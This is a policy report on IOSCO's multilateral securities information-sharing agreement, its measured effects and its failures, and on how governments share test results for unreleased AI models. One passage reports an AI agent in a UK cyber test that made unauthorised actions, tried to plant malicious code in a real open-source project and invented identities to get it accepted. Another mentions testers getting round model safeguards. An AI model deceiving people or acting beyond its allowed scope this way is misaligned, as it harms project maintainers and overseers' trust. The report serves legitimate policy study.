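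The Enhanced MMoU has grown less than half as fast as the original MMoU, which had about 80 signatories after eight years. The lack of penalties is probably only part of the explanation, because the original reached 26 signatories in about two and a half years, before IOSCO had set any deadline. The Enhanced MMoU took roughly eight years to reach a similar number.

The new powers are harder to obtain, because a legislature may be more reluctant to give a securities regulator access to phone records than to bank records. The benefit of signing is also smaller, because regulators that have signed only the MMoU can already get the most common kinds of evidence through it, and a counterpart with greater powers may choose to use those powers on their behalf. IOSCO set up a working group to find out why members were slow to apply, and credits the group with an increase in applications in 2024.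 By the end of that year, 32 jurisdictions had applied.

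## Whether the agreement works: use, measured effects and failures

Regulators use the MMoU often. IOSCO counted 56 exchanges of information in 2003 and 5,532 in 2021, a nearly hundredfold rise over eighteen years (IOSCO's announcement mistakenly gives eight). By the end of 2024, the total since the agreement began was about 63,000.

### What the request figures can show

The table's figures for 2016 and 2017 come from academic papers that Roger Silvers attached to *Outsourcing and third-party relationships* (2021), a letter to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. The figure for 2024 includes exchanges under the Enhanced MMoU.

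| Year | Exchanges or requests |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 56 |
| 2006 | 526 |
| 2016 | 3,330 |
| 2017 | 4,803 |
| 2021 | 5,532 |
| 2024 | 6,359 |

Part of the growth reflects new members. The eight signatories of the first year formed 28 pairs, while the 130 at the end of 2024 formed 8,385. On average, each pair therefore exchanged information less than once in 2024. A few regulators make many of the requests. Those of France, the United States and Britain made 1,063 of the 3,330 requests in 2016, or nearly a third. Many pairs probably exchange nothing in a typical year.

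New members cannot explain all of the growth, however. The count rose by 44% between 2016 and 2017, when few regulators were left to join, so existing signatories must have been using the agreement more, unless IOSCO changed how it counts. Growth was slower between 2021 and 2024, at about 5% a year.

IOSCO does not make entirely clear what it is counting. In its anniversary announcement, it described the 2021 figure both as requests and as exchanges of information, although a regulator can make a request and receive nothing. A broker's licensing history and ten years of bank statements might each count as one exchange. IOSCO does not report how long answers took, how complete they were or how often regulators refused. Without the MMoU, some requests would have gone through bilateral memoranda, so the increase in the count overstates the increase in cooperation.

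Some evidence suggests that the agreement has weaknesses. According to IOSCO's annual report, the Screening Group wrote guidance for signatories in 2024 on sharing information effectively and on time, and on sending help without being asked. It presumably saw room for improvement in both. IOSCO's October 2025 review of crypto-asset regulation found that regulators' use of existing mechanisms for sharing information across borders "remains relatively limited", even though most large crypto firms operate worldwide. This is partly because many countries are still writing their rules for these firms. The review also recommended considering better ways to cooperate outside enforcement.

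### More SEC cases against foreign companies

To measure the agreement's effect, researchers need to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Most of this research is by Silvers, an accounting professor at the University of Utah and former senior economist at the SEC.

His method relies on regulators having joined at different times. Singapore joined in 2005, which immediately linked it to every regulator that had already signed. Its links with Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland followed in 2006, 2007 and 2010, when those countries joined. Economists call events spread out in this way staggered shocks. If cooperation matters, the outcome he measures should change between Singapore and Denmark in 2006, but not between Singapore and Switzerland until 2010. A financial crisis affects all these pairs at about the same time, so it cannot easily explain changes that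 occur when each pair becomes linked.

*Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators* (Silvers, 2020) first examines SEC enforcement against foreign companies listed in the United States. The sample covers 1,652 companies from 59 countries and territories between 1995 and 2010, or 14,592 company-years when each company is counted once per year in the sample. The SEC took action in 0.63% of the company-years in which the home regulator had not applied to join the MMoU, and in 1.92% of those in which it had. Most of the cases concerned false accounts or insider trading.

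Timing explains part of the threefold difference. Across the whole sample, the rate of SEC action rose from 0.45% in 1995–2001 to 1.74% in 2002–2010. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which greatly tightened company and audit law, and the SEC's budget also grew. Because all the applications came in the later period, some of the difference would have appeared even if the MMoU had no effect.

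Silvers therefore ran a test that allows for changes common to all countries in a given year and for permanent differences between countries. In this test the odds of an SEC action were 2.2 times as high after the home regulator applied, compared with 2.8 times in the main version. Both versions take account of company size, share-price volatility and recent private lawsuits, which might indicate that companies were behaving worse. Canadian and British companies make up 39% of the sample, but leaving them out barely changed the result.

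This test dates the change from a regulator's application rather than its signature. The gap is typically about 14 months, during which the SEC cannot send the applicant requests under the MMoU, and some applicants fail the screening. Part of the increase could therefore have come from new laws, or from a government's greater willingness to help, before the agreement applied. The data also do not show whether foreign regulators supplied evidence in the extra cases.

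Silvers's 2018 summary, *The Effects of Cross-Border Cooperation on Enforcement and Earnings Attributes*, also compares the MMoU with the SEC's older bilateral agreements. It reports that the bilateral agreements made no discernible difference to enforcement, and concludes that a network gives regulators stronger incentives to cooperate. In the published article, a first bilateral agreement with the SEC still had no clear effect, but where a country had a second one, the odds of enforcement were about three times as high. That is similar to the estimate for the MMoU, although only a tenth of the sample had a second agreement.

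According to the 2018 summary, foreign companies listed in the United States also reported losses sooner and showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings after their home regulators applied to join the agreement. This would make sense if managers had become more afraid of the SEC.

### Cheaper trading in foreign-listed shares

A dealer in shares quotes one price for buying and a slightly higher one for selling. The gap, called the bid-ask spread, is a cost to investors. Dealers widen it if they fear trading with people who have inside information, because dealers tend to lose money on those trades. If regulators can catch insiders who trade through foreign accounts, spreads should narrow, most of all for companies whose shares trade outside their home country.

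Silvers tested this with more than 1.1 million quarterly observations of shares from 2000 to mid-2014. He compared shares listed abroad with purely domestic shares in the same market and quarter, before and after the agreement linked the company's home regulator with the foreign market's regulator. This comparison removes the effect of any new law or crisis that affects all shares in a market equally.

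His estimates changed between an early summary, *The Influence of Cross-Border Cooperation on Equity Market Liquidity* (2018), and the article of 2020.

| Shares | Narrowing of spreads, 2018 summary | Narrowing of spreads, 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Shares trading in a foreign market | 18–25%, on top of the domestic effect | 25–35% in the main results; 18–35% in the introduction |
| Home-market shares of companies also listed abroad | Not given | 6–9% |
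| All shares in a signatory's market | 7–13% | 7–13%, in a footnote |

The estimate for all shares deserves the least weight. Silvers warns in a footnote that it is "not as well identified", because other changes in a country could have contributed. Without the comparison to domestic shares, there is no good way to separate the MMoU's effect from a general improvement in the market.

The 9% figure for home-market shares is also doubtful. Silvers measures spreads in logarithms, so a coefficient of θ means a change of e^θ − 1. For foreign-listed shares, the main coefficient of −0.433 gives e^−0.433 − 1 = −0.35, which is the 35% narrowing in the table. The two coefficients for home-market shares, −0.069 and −0.062, are only weakly significant and correspond to narrowings of about 7% and 6%.

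The result for foreign-listed shares is stronger. Their average spread fell from about 1.15% of the share price before the link to 0.80% afterwards. Someone who bought $10,000 of shares and immediately sold them would have lost about $80 instead of $115. Spreads began to narrow three quarters before the link and continued to do so for another three. Silvers attributes the early start to investors noticing new laws and pending applications. This is plausible, but it makes the effect of joining harder to separate from the effect of the earlier reforms.

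The pattern across countries gives some support to his explanation. Cooperation should have the largest effect where the law had previously obstructed it most, and in one test, spreads narrowed by 41% where the company's home country had a blocking statute and the foreign market's country did not, compared with about 35% where neither had one. Spreads did not change significantly where the foreign market's country had a blocking statute, perhaps because its regulator was more reluctant to pursue cases abroad.

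### More investment across borders

*Does regulatory cooperation help integrate equity markets?*, the second paper attached to the letter, looks at how much stock investors in one country own in another. Silvers used an International Monetary Fund survey covering 88 investing countries and 203 destinations from 2001 to 2017. When the MMoU linked two countries, he compared the change in investment between them with changes for other pairs that included one of the two. If Singapore was attracting more money from everywhere in 2006, for instance, that increase would not count as an effect of its new link with Denmark.

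Investment between linked countries was about 11% higher as a result. A more traditional statistical method gave 20%, but Silvers prefers the lower estimate because the other method handles the many country pairs with no investment badly. To check whether chance could explain the effect, he also assigned the countries' joining dates at random 1,000 times, and 32 of those trials produced an effect as large as the real one.

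Silvers puts the effect at roughly $1.8 trillion, or 11% of average cross-border shareholdings over the period. This is probably too high, because the calculation applies the increase to all holdings, including those between countries that the MMoU had not yet linked or never linked. He also notes that in some cases investors may have withdrawn less money rather than invested more.

The increase was larger between distant countries (15%) than between close ones (5%), which fits the idea that foreign investors worry most about what they cannot easily check. There was no increase in countries that restrict foreign investment directly, where a regulator's promise to share bank records does not help investors who are barred from buying shares.

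If foreigners own more of a country's shares, prices there should move more closely with world markets. Silvers found that world markets explained about 12% more of the movement in a country's share prices after it joined, although the measure rose in only 33 of the 54 countries he examined. This test is weaker than the one on investment because it treats each country as changing on a single date, so it cannot compare one of the country's links with another.

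An earlier paper by Mark Lang, Mark Maffett, James Omartian and Silvers, *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment*, studied companies from 27 countries with shares listed in the United States. It found that once the MMoU linked the SEC with a company's home regulator, investment funds in third countries moved money into that company and out of companies from the same country that had no American listing. These funds benefited from American oversight even though their own regulators had done nothing.

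Lang and his co-authors found no net change in investment between countries, which seems to contradict the 11% increase. But they noted that their study was poorly suited to detecting such a change, because it could not allow for economic changes that made a whole country more attractive. The later paper could allow for these, so it is better evidence on total investment. Investors could have both put more money into a country and favoured its companies with American listings.

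### How much of this is due to the MMoU

All of these studies rely on the assumption that countries did not join just when enforcement or investment would have risen anyway. Silvers argues that the timing was close to accidental, because the political push came from the September 11 attacks rather than from markets, and because the date a country joined depended on obscure secrecy laws and on how busy the reviewers were.

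The pressure to join may have come from outside, but countries still chose when to apply. Some, such as Uruguay, applied alongside wider reforms. A government that wants to clean up its market might change its law, join the MMoU and become more helpful to the SEC at about the same time.

This objection is strongest against the enforcement study, where all the American-listed companies from a country change status on one date. It has less force against the studies of foreign-listed shares and cross-border investment. Uruguay's new securities law should affect investors from every country, whereas Silvers looks for changes between Uruguay and the particular countries that the MMoU has just linked to it. Another event could explain his results only if it affected the same pairs of countries in the same years. When he controlled for trade, tax and investment treaties and for the amount of trade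 between countries, the estimate for investment hardly changed.

How the MMoU produces these effects is less clear. Silvers had no data on requests between particular regulators, so a pair that never exchanged a document counts the same as the SEC and its busiest partner. The possibility of cooperation may influence investors and deter fraudsters even when nobody makes a request. But investors may also be responding to the fact that a country passed IOSCO's review. Comparing pairs that answer most requests with pairs that answer few would help separate these explanations, but IOSCO does not appear to publish the necessary figures.

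The results are still useful evidence against the view, which several legal scholars had held, that such agreements have no effect if nobody can enforce them. Their main limitation is that nearly all come from one researcher and his co-authors. Independent research using other data could make the case much stronger or weaker.

None of the studies measures whether regulators kept each other's secrets. If an official in A sold the Larch Holdings file, the sale would not show up in SEC case numbers, share spreads or investment flows. Silvers also says his 2020 article leaves out the agreement's costs, including the work it creates for regulators and firms and the loss of financial privacy.

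The agreement's success may also worsen a problem that Silvers warned about in his letter to the Financial Stability Board: as more countries cooperate, the remaining ones become more attractive to firms that want to avoid oversight. He suggested that supervisors name the countries where a bank's important suppliers may be based, but admitted that such a list would also help fraudsters choose where to go.

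### Audit papers from China

In the best-known failure of cooperation, the SEC could not get audit papers from China for years, even though the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) had joined the MMoU in 2007. Audit papers are an auditor's records of what it checked, such as a bank's letter confirming how much cash a company has. If the cash turns out not to exist, the papers help investigators work out whether the auditor was deceived, careless or complicit.

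US law requires accounting firms that audit US-listed companies, including foreign firms, to give the SEC their audit papers on request. Chinese law restricts the export of state secrets and official archives, and the authorities interpreted both terms broadly. In October 2009 the CSRC and two other Chinese agencies issued rules requiring audit papers for overseas listings to stay in China unless the authorities approved their transfer. An auditor in Shanghai could then face penalties in China for handing over its papers and in the US for withholding them.

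The 2009 rules came two years after China joined, so the reviewers who screened its application could not have considered them. The MMoU also gave the SEC a weak basis for complaint, because it does not explicitly list audit papers and the CSRC could refuse by citing domestic law or an essential national interest.

The dispute escalated after a series of accounting scandals at Chinese companies listed in the United States. In 2011 Deloitte's Chinese firm resigned as auditor of one of these companies, Longtop Financial Technologies. The SEC demanded the firm's papers and then went to court to get them, but the firm said Chinese law prevented it from complying. In December 2012 the SEC brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of five international accounting networks. In January 2014 an administrative judge ruled that four of the affiliates should be suspended from practising before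 the SEC for six months.

The suspension never took effect. The CSRC had begun sending the SEC some papers, including Longtop's, after talks between the two governments in 2013, and the four firms settled for $500,000 each in February 2015. The SEC did eventually get documents through requests to the CSRC, but only after it had threatened the auditors' American business.

Silvers's results are compatible with this history but easy to misread. His enforcement data end in 2010, before the worst of the dispute. The data include six SEC actions in 222 company-years for Chinese companies, more than twice the average rate. The SEC can bring a case with evidence from banks, witnesses and its own files, so a rise in cases does not show that a foreign regulator is providing everything the SEC needs.

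A separate dispute concerned the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB) routine inspections of firms that audit US-listed companies. These inspections are supervision, and the PCAOB is not a signatory to the MMoU. A 2013 agreement let it request Chinese audit papers for its investigations, but China still did not allow full inspections. China's revised securities law, in force since March 2020, bars foreign regulators from investigating directly on Chinese territory and requires official consent before anyone there sends them securities documents.

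Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the PCAOB could not fully inspect a company's auditor for three consecutive years, the SEC had to ban US trading in the company's shares. Congress later shortened this to two years. The threat covered companies as large as Alibaba, so China now also stood to lose by refusing access.

In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. It lets the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete audit papers, interview the staff involved and pass information to the SEC. Inspectors may view some personal data but not take it away. That autumn the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong to inspect two firms, and in December it announced that it had obtained full access for the first time. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight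 audits they reviewed.

The two sides found a way to let inspectors see sensitive material while protecting it, but they did so outside the MMoU and under the threat of a trading ban. By 2026 China had not joined the Enhanced MMoU, which provides for access to audit papers. American access therefore still appears to depend on the 2022 agreement and the law behind it, which has no expiry date. If China blocked inspections again, the PCAOB could make a new finding against it and restart the two-year countdown to a trading ban.

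## What governments share about unreleased AI models today

No agreement like the MMoU exists for advanced AI models. The governments that test them belong to a network that works mostly on testing methods, and a few have also signed bilateral memoranda. Neither arrangement seems to include a procedure for requesting another government's confidential results. In nearly every known case, a government got an unreleased model directly from the developer, so its access depended on the developer's consent. Access to American models also depends increasingly on the US government.

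### The network of institutes

AI safety institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched a network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members described themselves as technical organisations that would help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI. On sharing, they said only that their joint work might include the results of domestic tests, where appropriate. IOSCO's members had promised more in their 1986 resolution, which at least called on them to help one another.

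At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The membership was unchanged, judging by the list in UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. The network has since met in Seoul and issued a document on good practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

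The network's joint tests have used models that were already available, and the network as a whole does not appear to have tested an unreleased one. In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. The test covered the model's general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts that were not in a document it was given. A second exercise tested two more downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages including Kiswahili and Telugu. In 2025 the members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber risks.

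Downloadable models make such exercises easy, because each institute can run its own copy without asking the developer or protecting anything confidential. The exercises are still useful preparation for sharing secret results later. If two institutes get different scores from the same model because one allowed it more attempts, neither can rely on the other's figures without knowing how the test was run. But the exercises provide little evidence of whether the members would trust one another with a trade secret.

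### Memoranda between two governments

The United States and Britain signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. Their institutes planned to develop a common approach to testing, exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to share information across all their work, subject to national law and contracts. An institute usually receives an unreleased model under a contract with the developer. If that contract forbids the institute to share what it learns, the memorandum does not override it.

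Singapore and Britain signed their memorandum in November 2024. It covers joint research and work towards shared standards and guidance. Neither memorandum appears to have anything like the MMoU's request form, its list of permissible uses or its duty to give reasons for a refusal.

In June 2024 the British AI Safety Institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to its American counterpart under the memorandum between the two institutes. Anthropic announced this itself, so it evidently had no objection. This is the clearest public example of one government giving another its findings on an unreleased model.

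### Models that both governments tested

Later that year the two institutes went further and tested the same models before release.

| Model | Who tested it before release | Who gave access | What the governments published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Britain, which sent its results to the US | Anthropic | No joint report |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Both | Anthropic | Joint report, four weeks after release |
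| OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | Both | OpenAI | Joint report, about two weeks after release |

Both joint reports covered biology, hacking and software development. On a set of public hacking challenges, the American institute found that the upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% and o1 solved 45%. The report on Sonnet also covered its safeguards, which American testers got around in most cases using already public methods. The institutes described their findings as preliminary because they had the models for only a short time.

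In both joint tests, each institute had its own access to the model, so neither had to pass it to the other. This removed much of the difficulty that the MMoU deals with. Anthropic and OpenAI had already decided to trust both governments, and when the institutes shared findings, each revealed little that the other could not have found itself. Sharing findings with a third government that the developer had not approved would have been much harder.

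In 2025 both institutes also looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can operate a computer. CAISI had some early access but did its main tests after the release. The institutes officially published less about this work, and most of what the public knows about the results comes from OpenAI's own account.

Officials have since told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implements a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI may still send its findings to other governments privately, but the pause makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether it does.

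### Access by agreement

CAISI gets models through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, an American think tank. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). The same month, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the administration had no legal authority to force developers to submit their models and should build on these agreements instead.

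Britain's institute also relies on consent. It is a directorate of a government department and has no statutory power to demand a model. A securities regulator, by contrast, can threaten a bank with penalties for withholding a customer's file. An institute without such power can share what it has been given, but it cannot promise another government that it will obtain anything.

### The executive order of June 2026

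Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

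Officials were to design a voluntary framework for these models within 60 days. Under it, a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The period ends when the developer shares the model with those partners, which may be well before the public can use it, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. A foreign government that qualified as a trusted partner would therefore normally get the model after the US government did.

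The order requires protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and cybersecurity, and precautions against misuse by insiders. It does not mention foreign governments. Developers and the government together choose the trusted partners, who are meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. An allied AI safety institute might qualify by promoting secure innovation, but it is not an obvious fit.

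The order also shifts the central role in the American system from CAISI, the US member of the international network, to the NSA, which decides which models are covered. CAISI's parent agency is only consulted in this process. The most sensitive results may therefore be held by officials who work with foreign intelligence agencies rather than with foreign AI institutes, and may be classified.

The White House finished the framework around 1 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its contents from people briefed at White House meetings:

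- it covers only closed models, meaning those whose developers do not let the public download them;
- the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them;
- officials from several agencies take part in the review, and access for government employees is limited.

Companies were encouraged to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Neither "state-of-the-art model" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. When Axios asked about this while reporting *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply. More than two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, still listed whether the framework rules out sharing models with other governments as an unanswered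 question.

Officially, no developer needs permission to release a model, because the order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. Adam Conner disputes that this is true in practice in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. His example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and a broad launch had to wait until the administration approved it in July. OpenAI agreed to this, but it had just seen the government use compulsory powers against a competitor.

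### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version for selected organisations. Three days later, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

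The department eased the ban two weeks later. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions would regain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The episode showed that Washington could cut off foreign access to a model overnight. The restriction applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a British tester could not get round such an order just by visiting the developer's offices in San Francisco. American export rules often work in a similar way, treating the sharing of controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. An exemption for allied institutes would give their testers access, but the government does not appear to have announced one.

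Export controls can therefore have much the same effect as a blocking law under the MMoU, but screening is less likely to catch them. The Commerce Department imposed these controls within three days of a release. By reviewing American law in May, Britain could at most have learned that the power to impose them existed, not which model it would lose in June.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the order and the controls as signs that decisions about access are moving out of open politics.

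### Foreign governments and the Mythos models

Britain was at first well placed to test unreleased models. In April 2026 its AI Security Institute published results on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available. The model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in three of ten. Because the institute published these scores, any government could read them without a sharing agreement.

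Then on 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with the company.

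Anthropic has not explained the decision. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that British officials feared American developers were becoming protectionist. Anthropic's statement about coordinating with Washington is consistent with that fear, as are the export controls in June.

Incidents during the British institute's cyber tests may also have made Anthropic hesitate to send it a stronger model, though they do not explain why comparable American organisations reportedly got it. In August the institute reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the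 person in charge to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, and a human rejected the code. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls had contributed, and paused some outside cyber tests while it tightened its precautions.

The institute still tested another American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its release in the same week. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* therefore said the decision on Mythos 5.1 might be an exception. It also quoted Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, as saying that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth".

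The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then, Mythos 5.1 had replaced it as Anthropic's strongest model, and TNW noted that ENISA did not have the newer model. Britain had tested Mythos 5 by August, but there is no public sign that the EU could request Britain's results or that Britain would have been free to share them.

### What the EU can demand

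The delay may seem odd, because the EU has the strongest legal powers over developers of any network member. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents, including test results. Under Article 92, it can test the model itself if the documents do not show whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU market. It can access the model through an online connection or by other means, which may include access to the source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers started in August 2026.

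The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act are much less useful before a model is released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model will exceed a set amount of training computation, so officials may learn early that a powerful model is coming, but this does not give them a right to test it before launch. If a company offers a model only to organisations in the United States, it is doubtful that the Commission can demand access to it.

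ENISA is also separate from the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. ENISA obtained Mythos 5 by negotiation, so its tests are not evidence that the powers in the Act work.

### The law that protects the material

The table compares how the law in four members of the network would protect another government's test results, with Singapore as the Asian example.

| | Public requests for documents | Secrecy duties of staff | Main weakness |
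|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Exemptions for classified material, material another statute protects, and commercial secrets | Up to a year in prison for disclosing trade secrets | No shield written for AI test results |
| Britain | Exemptions for foreign governments' confidences, commercial interests and national security | Up to two years in prison for damaging disclosures | Several exemptions give way to the public interest |
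| European Union | Exceptions for international relations and commercial interests | Professional secrecy under the EU treaties and Article 78 | Rules for sending material abroad may exclude institutes |
| Singapore | No general right to request them | Up to two years in prison for disclosing official secrets | The institute grew out of a university centre |

In the United States, CAISI lacks the SEC's protection against disclosure and has to rely on FOIA's exemptions. Exemption 3 protects material that another federal statute tells agencies to withhold, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the statutes that courts have accepted. CAISI might be able to use one that protects commercial secrets, but only for those it received under a cooperative research agreement. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial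 information from outside the government. It would probably protect a description of how a developer built a model, but a foreign institute's finding that the model can help make a weapon is less clearly commercial.

Classification is the strongest protection. Under the executive order on classified information, American officials can classify what a foreign government gives them in confidence, and they presume that leaking it would harm national security. They can then withhold it from the public under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act. But only people with security clearances may read it, which could exclude some of CAISI's scientists and nearly everyone at the developer who would have to fix any problem it describes.

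British law deals with foreign confidences more directly. Section 27 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts from disclosure any confidential information obtained from another state. Information counts as confidential if Britain obtained it on terms that require secrecy, or if the other state could reasonably expect secrecy. A non-binding memorandum could therefore have legal effect, as the MMoU does under the SEC's statute. Officials must still release the information if the public interest in disclosure is at least as strong as the interest in secrecy. Information is absolutely exempt if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over, but this exemption covers only what the institute received from others. The institute would need a different exemption for scores from its own tests.

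The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for a British civil servant to leak a foreign government's confidential information if the leak is damaging. The information's confidentiality may be enough to prove that the leak was damaging.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these rules written for AI. It requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. They may ask only for data they strictly need, must have adequate cybersecurity and must delete the data once they no longer need it. The MMoU has no equivalent cybersecurity or deletion requirement.

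Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states send confidential information to a foreign "regulatory authority" if its country has signed a confidentiality arrangement guaranteeing adequate protection. Requiring such an arrangement resembles IOSCO's screening, though the EU alone would judge whether the protection was adequate. The British and American institutes test models but do not regulate anyone, so they may not count as regulatory authorities. On a strict reading, the Commission could sign an arrangement with Britain and still be unable to send its institute a file under this clause.

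Singapore has no freedom-of-information act, so journalists cannot use one to demand another government's test results. Its Official Secrets Act punishes officials and people working under government contracts who reveal information they received in confidence. But Singapore built its AI safety institute on a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, so a foreign government would want to know which staff count as officials or contractors, and whether the university's employment terms require the rest to keep test results confidential.

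### The American framework under FOIA

A lawsuit over the White House framework gives some idea of how American officials use these exemptions. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework in August 2026, along with records of its legal authority and the companies taking part. The group sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Two weeks later it narrowed its request to four categories, including documents identifying the trusted partners.

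On 30 October, the White House withheld all 30 records, totaling 60 pages, that it had found on its framework for reviewing AI models before release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). They included the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

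Officials cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the Freedom of Information Act to withhold the framework. Exemption 5, which protects internal discussions between agencies, may be the weakest of the three because White House staff had gone over the finished framework with companies on 4 August. A judge could still order the release of some pages.

The withheld records contain the rules for access, not test results, and an ally that wants to exchange material with CAISI needs to know those rules. Unless American officials have told it privately, the ally cannot check what security a trusted partner must have or whether a foreign institute can become one. The refusal might still reassure a foreign government, since it suggests that American officials would also fight to keep that government's test results secret.

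## Applying the memorandum's rules to model access and test results

Suppose a developer called Kestrel gives the AI safety institute in country A access to an unreleased model for 30 days. On day 9, A's testers find that the model can break into a controller that many electricity companies use in their substations. In four out of ten attempts, it finds a previously unreported flaw and writes working code to exploit it. Country B has no comparable model, but its grid uses the same controller. On day 12, B's institute asks A for the test results. A week later, it asks for access to the model to check other equipment on its grid. Here A holds the information and B asks for it, the reverse of the Larch case.

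Writers on AI governance have compared AI institutions with existing bodies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) compares them with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, and the UN agencies for telecommunications and civil aviation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers the International Atomic Energy Agency. A volume from Microsoft adds the physics laboratory CERN, the UN's climate panel and the banking regulators. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) compares AI safety institutes with the American agency that crash-tests cars. None of these works uses the MMoU as its main model, and the rule-by-rule comparison here is this report's own.

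| MMoU rule | Test results | Live access |
|---|---|---|
| Written request | Carries over, with a deadline added | Needs change, because the developer must agree |
| Stated purpose | Needs change: a specific risk replaces the suspected breach | Needs the same change, plus a test plan |
| Permissible uses | Need change: a shorter list, with bans on commercial and offensive use | Fail as they stand; the developer's contract sets the terms |
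| Compelled disclosure | Carries over, with notice to the developer and a duty to report leaks | Carries over for transcripts and notes |
| Refusal | Needs change: the developer's consent becomes an issue | Fails as a limit, because the developer can refuse for any reason |
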